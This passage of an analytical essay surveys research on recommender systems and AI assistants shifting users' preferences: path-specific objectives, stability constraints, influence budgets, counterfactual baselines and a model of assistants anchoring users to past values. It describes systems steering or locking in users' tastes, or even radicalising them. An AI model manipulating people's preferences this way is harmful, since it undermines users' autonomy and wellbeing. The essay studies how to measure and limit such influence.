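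If the default is doing nothing, then on day 1 of the essays-and-clips example the system would score the next five days by A's preferences, whatever it planned to show. A clip would not score higher for turning the user into B, and the best plan would be five essays followed by five clips. This resembles baseline-path scoring, except that the system makes a new prediction from the user's current preferences at every decision. If a friend turned the user into B by showing them a clip on day 2, the system would switch to clips.

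Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes them in. A robot with the path-specific objective takes the long way round, because it gets no credit for moving the person. If the person falls in anyway, it takes the short path, even if it knocked them in by accident. A recommender with this objective would likewise exploit a change of taste it had caused by accident.

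A system with no incentive to change a user's preferences might still change them often. Suppose a user starts with preferences A, which rate a clip at 7 instead of 4. The system would then show the clip on day 1 because A ranks it above an essay, and the user's preferences would change to B as a side effect. Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

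The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues didn't meet this condition. They used the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues, where every article increases readers' interest in its topic. Three versions of the method slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which speeds up the drift whether or not the system is rewarded for doing so. The method also requires knowing how a user's preferences would have changed several steps later if the system had acted differently. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't establish this, so outside a simulation a designer has to assume part of the answer.

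### Allowing no change at all

A stricter rule requires the user's preferences to follow the baseline path exactly. Within that limit, the system may maximise real-time satisfaction. This works well for the essays and clips. Essays don't affect when the user becomes B, so the rule allows the mixed plan and forbids earlier clips. But if each essay raised the chance of some other change from 10 per cent to 11, the rule would forbid essays too. Carroll and colleagues compared this rule with seven other objectives in 2024, and in most of the examples they tried, it allowed the system only to leave people alone.

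Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use the user's initial preferences as the baseline and try to keep them there. They represent a user's preferences p and an item q as arrows of length 1, and the user's rating of the item as their inner product, p·q. After seeing the item, the user's new preferences point in the direction of

p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how easily the user changes. Items that people like draw them closer, and items that they dislike push them away.

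In this model, a recommender needs to know little about its users to please them, because repeating any item they like slightly makes them like it more. Suppose η is 0.1 and a user first rates an item at 0.5. After seeing it ten times, they rate it at about 0.83, and after thirty times, at 0.995. Since satisfaction is so easy to produce, Dean and Morgenstern consider a different goal of keeping the user's preferences as close as possible to where they started.

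An item that matched the user perfectly would leave their preferences unchanged, but the catalogue may not contain one. The system can instead alternate between items that shift preferences in different directions. For someone whose taste lies midway between jazz and folk, the effects of equal amounts of each would roughly cancel out. Dean and Morgenstern show that a suitable mix exists if the catalogue is varied enough, and that the total shortfall from perfect stability then grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations. The system also has to learn the user's initial preferences, but each item it shows to do so changes them slightly.

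In this model, only recommendations change preferences, so keeping a user's preferences fixed is the same as not influencing them. In reality, friends, work and age also change people's preferences, and a system rewarded for stability would be rewarded for preventing those changes too. If it could keep the user from becoming B on day 6, it would. This is another form of lock-in, and Carroll and colleagues warned in 2022 against relying only on distance from initial preferences for the same reason.

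### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran allow some change but limit the amount. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the user's expected preferences under the system and their expected preferences under the baseline. A system is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step. B is a budget for the whole period, and δ is meant to prevent sudden changes. The baseline need not be the absence of any influence. For an AI tutor, they suggest comparing the pupil's preferences with those a human tutor would have produced.

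Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a moderate user has an even chance of ending up at either political extreme under the system, and would have stayed in the middle without it. Their expected position is the middle in both cases, so the distance is zero, even though the system is certain to make them an extremist. This would not happen if the formula compared the whole range of possible outcomes, as the rule that requires the exact baseline path does.

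The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If an assistant introduces Bob to opera and he still loves it years later, the distance from his baseline, in which he hates opera, is added each day. Over a long enough period, the total will exceed any fixed budget unless the assistant makes him lose interest. δ limits how far the user's preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, but not how fast they may change. With a large δ, they could move from one side of the baseline to the other overnight.

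Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the distance measure, the two limits and the baseline. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention would preserve preferences linked to addiction, discrimination or violence.

### "Without the system" after years of use

A designer can at least try to predict how a new user's preferences would develop without the platform. The right baseline is much less clear for someone who joined at 15 and is now 30.

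One possible baseline is how a user's preferences would develop if they stopped using the platform today. That prediction starts from preferences the platform may have shaped for fifteen years, and it treats all of them as the user's own. Updating the baseline every month has a similar problem, because each month's influence becomes part of the next baseline. On the circle from the 2022 simulation, a system that moved someone one degree a month would stay within a limit of two degrees a month and still move them 120 degrees in ten years. The experiment that switched off X's algorithmic feed also suggested that stopping does not undo earlier influence.

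The other option is to ask what the person would want if they had never joined. Carroll and colleagues suggest estimating this with two networks. One infers someone's initial preferences from their later choices, and the other simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. In their simulation, the first network's estimates were close to the best possible. But the simulated histories were only ten steps long and began with the user's first contact with the system. The method also recovers only initial preferences, not the beliefs or expectations that affected how the user changed. Applying it to the 30-year-old would mean inventing fifteen years of other friends, jobs and entertainment.

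Even a correct estimate of the preferences a user would have had without the platform might be the wrong baseline. Suppose the user discovered their profession through the platform. If they had never joined, they would have no interest in that work, so a system scored by those hypothetical preferences would recommend things that don't suit them. A penalty for departing from those preferences would count their career as harm.

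Other people complicate the question further, because someone who had never joined the platform would still have had friends and newspapers influenced by it. If nobody had joined, the whole society might have been different, and any one person's history contains little evidence of how.

Random content moved people's preferences in both simulations, so using it as the baseline doesn't settle these questions. A company could learn more by keeping a randomly chosen group of new users on a simple feed for several years. This would give it an average baseline for people who join now, but not for any particular person or for those who joined long ago. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers who can't say what doing nothing would mean should be more careful about influence.

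### An assistant that holds people back

Protecting people's old preferences can harm them too. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns what its user values and tends to draw them back to it. In their simulations there are 1,000 people, and a list of 60 numbers represents each person's values, V. The assistant's model of those values is M. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve the person best in present conditions. At each step,

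new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + influence of other people + random exploration

In the first equation, the assistant moves its model part of the way towards the user's current values, and λ is how quickly it does so. In the second equation, α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its model, and w is how quickly people learn from their own experience of the world.

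Suppose conditions change at a steady rate. If we leave out other people and random exploration, the user's values end up trailing E by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps

With w at 0.05, the value used in most of the simulations, the equations give:

| Pull α | Updating speed λ | Steps behind a steady change | Steps to close two-thirds of the gap after one sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pull) | any | 20 | about 22 |
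| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | about 43 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | about 132 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | about 44 |

Stronger anchoring makes people slower to adapt. Faster updating helps because it keeps M close to V, so the assistant pulls its user back towards recent preferences rather than much older ones. In the full simulations, recovery from sudden changes became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After an extreme change, people with α at 0.5 were still badly adapted when the run ended about 120 steps later. The equations imply that they would have recovered eventually if nothing else had changed, because the assistant's model would have caught up with them and the pull would have disappeared.

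Users may not notice that anything is wrong. In the model, they rely on an assistant less when its picture of them is out of date, that is, when M is far from V. Under steady change, the gap between M and V depends on λ but not on α, so although the users in the third row of the table are three times as far behind as those in the second, their assistants seem to understand them equally well.

The effect can also spread to the conditions themselves, which partly consist of what other people value. Tomašev and colleagues add a version in which institutions adapt to the population's average values. If institutions adapt as quickly as people learn and assistants exert no pull, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressures on it. This fraction falls to a third when α equals λ, and to a seventh when α is five times λ.

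These results depend heavily on how the model defines utility. A person's utility falls as the distance from E grows, measured from V for what they do themselves and from M for what they leave to the assistant. Utility therefore measures how well adapted a person is to current conditions, not whether any version of the person gets what they want. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady change, any increase in α lowers utility. This is hardly surprising given their definition, because utility is always highest at E and the assistant's only information about E is what its user has already learned. If we scored the same people by their initial values, stronger anchoring would look better, because it keeps them closer to where they began.

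Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish healthy changes from harmful ones. If a society were abandoning its protections for human rights, E would move that way too, and assistants that slowed people down would count as failures. Faster updating has a similar weakness. The assistants in the model only pull people back towards their own past, but a real one might turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and, if it updated quickly, serve his new preferences almost at once.

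Tomašev and colleagues also test an assistant that pulls less strongly and updates faster whenever its user is far from E. In the simulation, this lets people move away from their old values after a sudden change. A real assistant can't observe E, and they say it would have to rely on indirect signals. To use these signals, it would need to tell whether its user had failed to keep up with a change or had good reason not to follow it.
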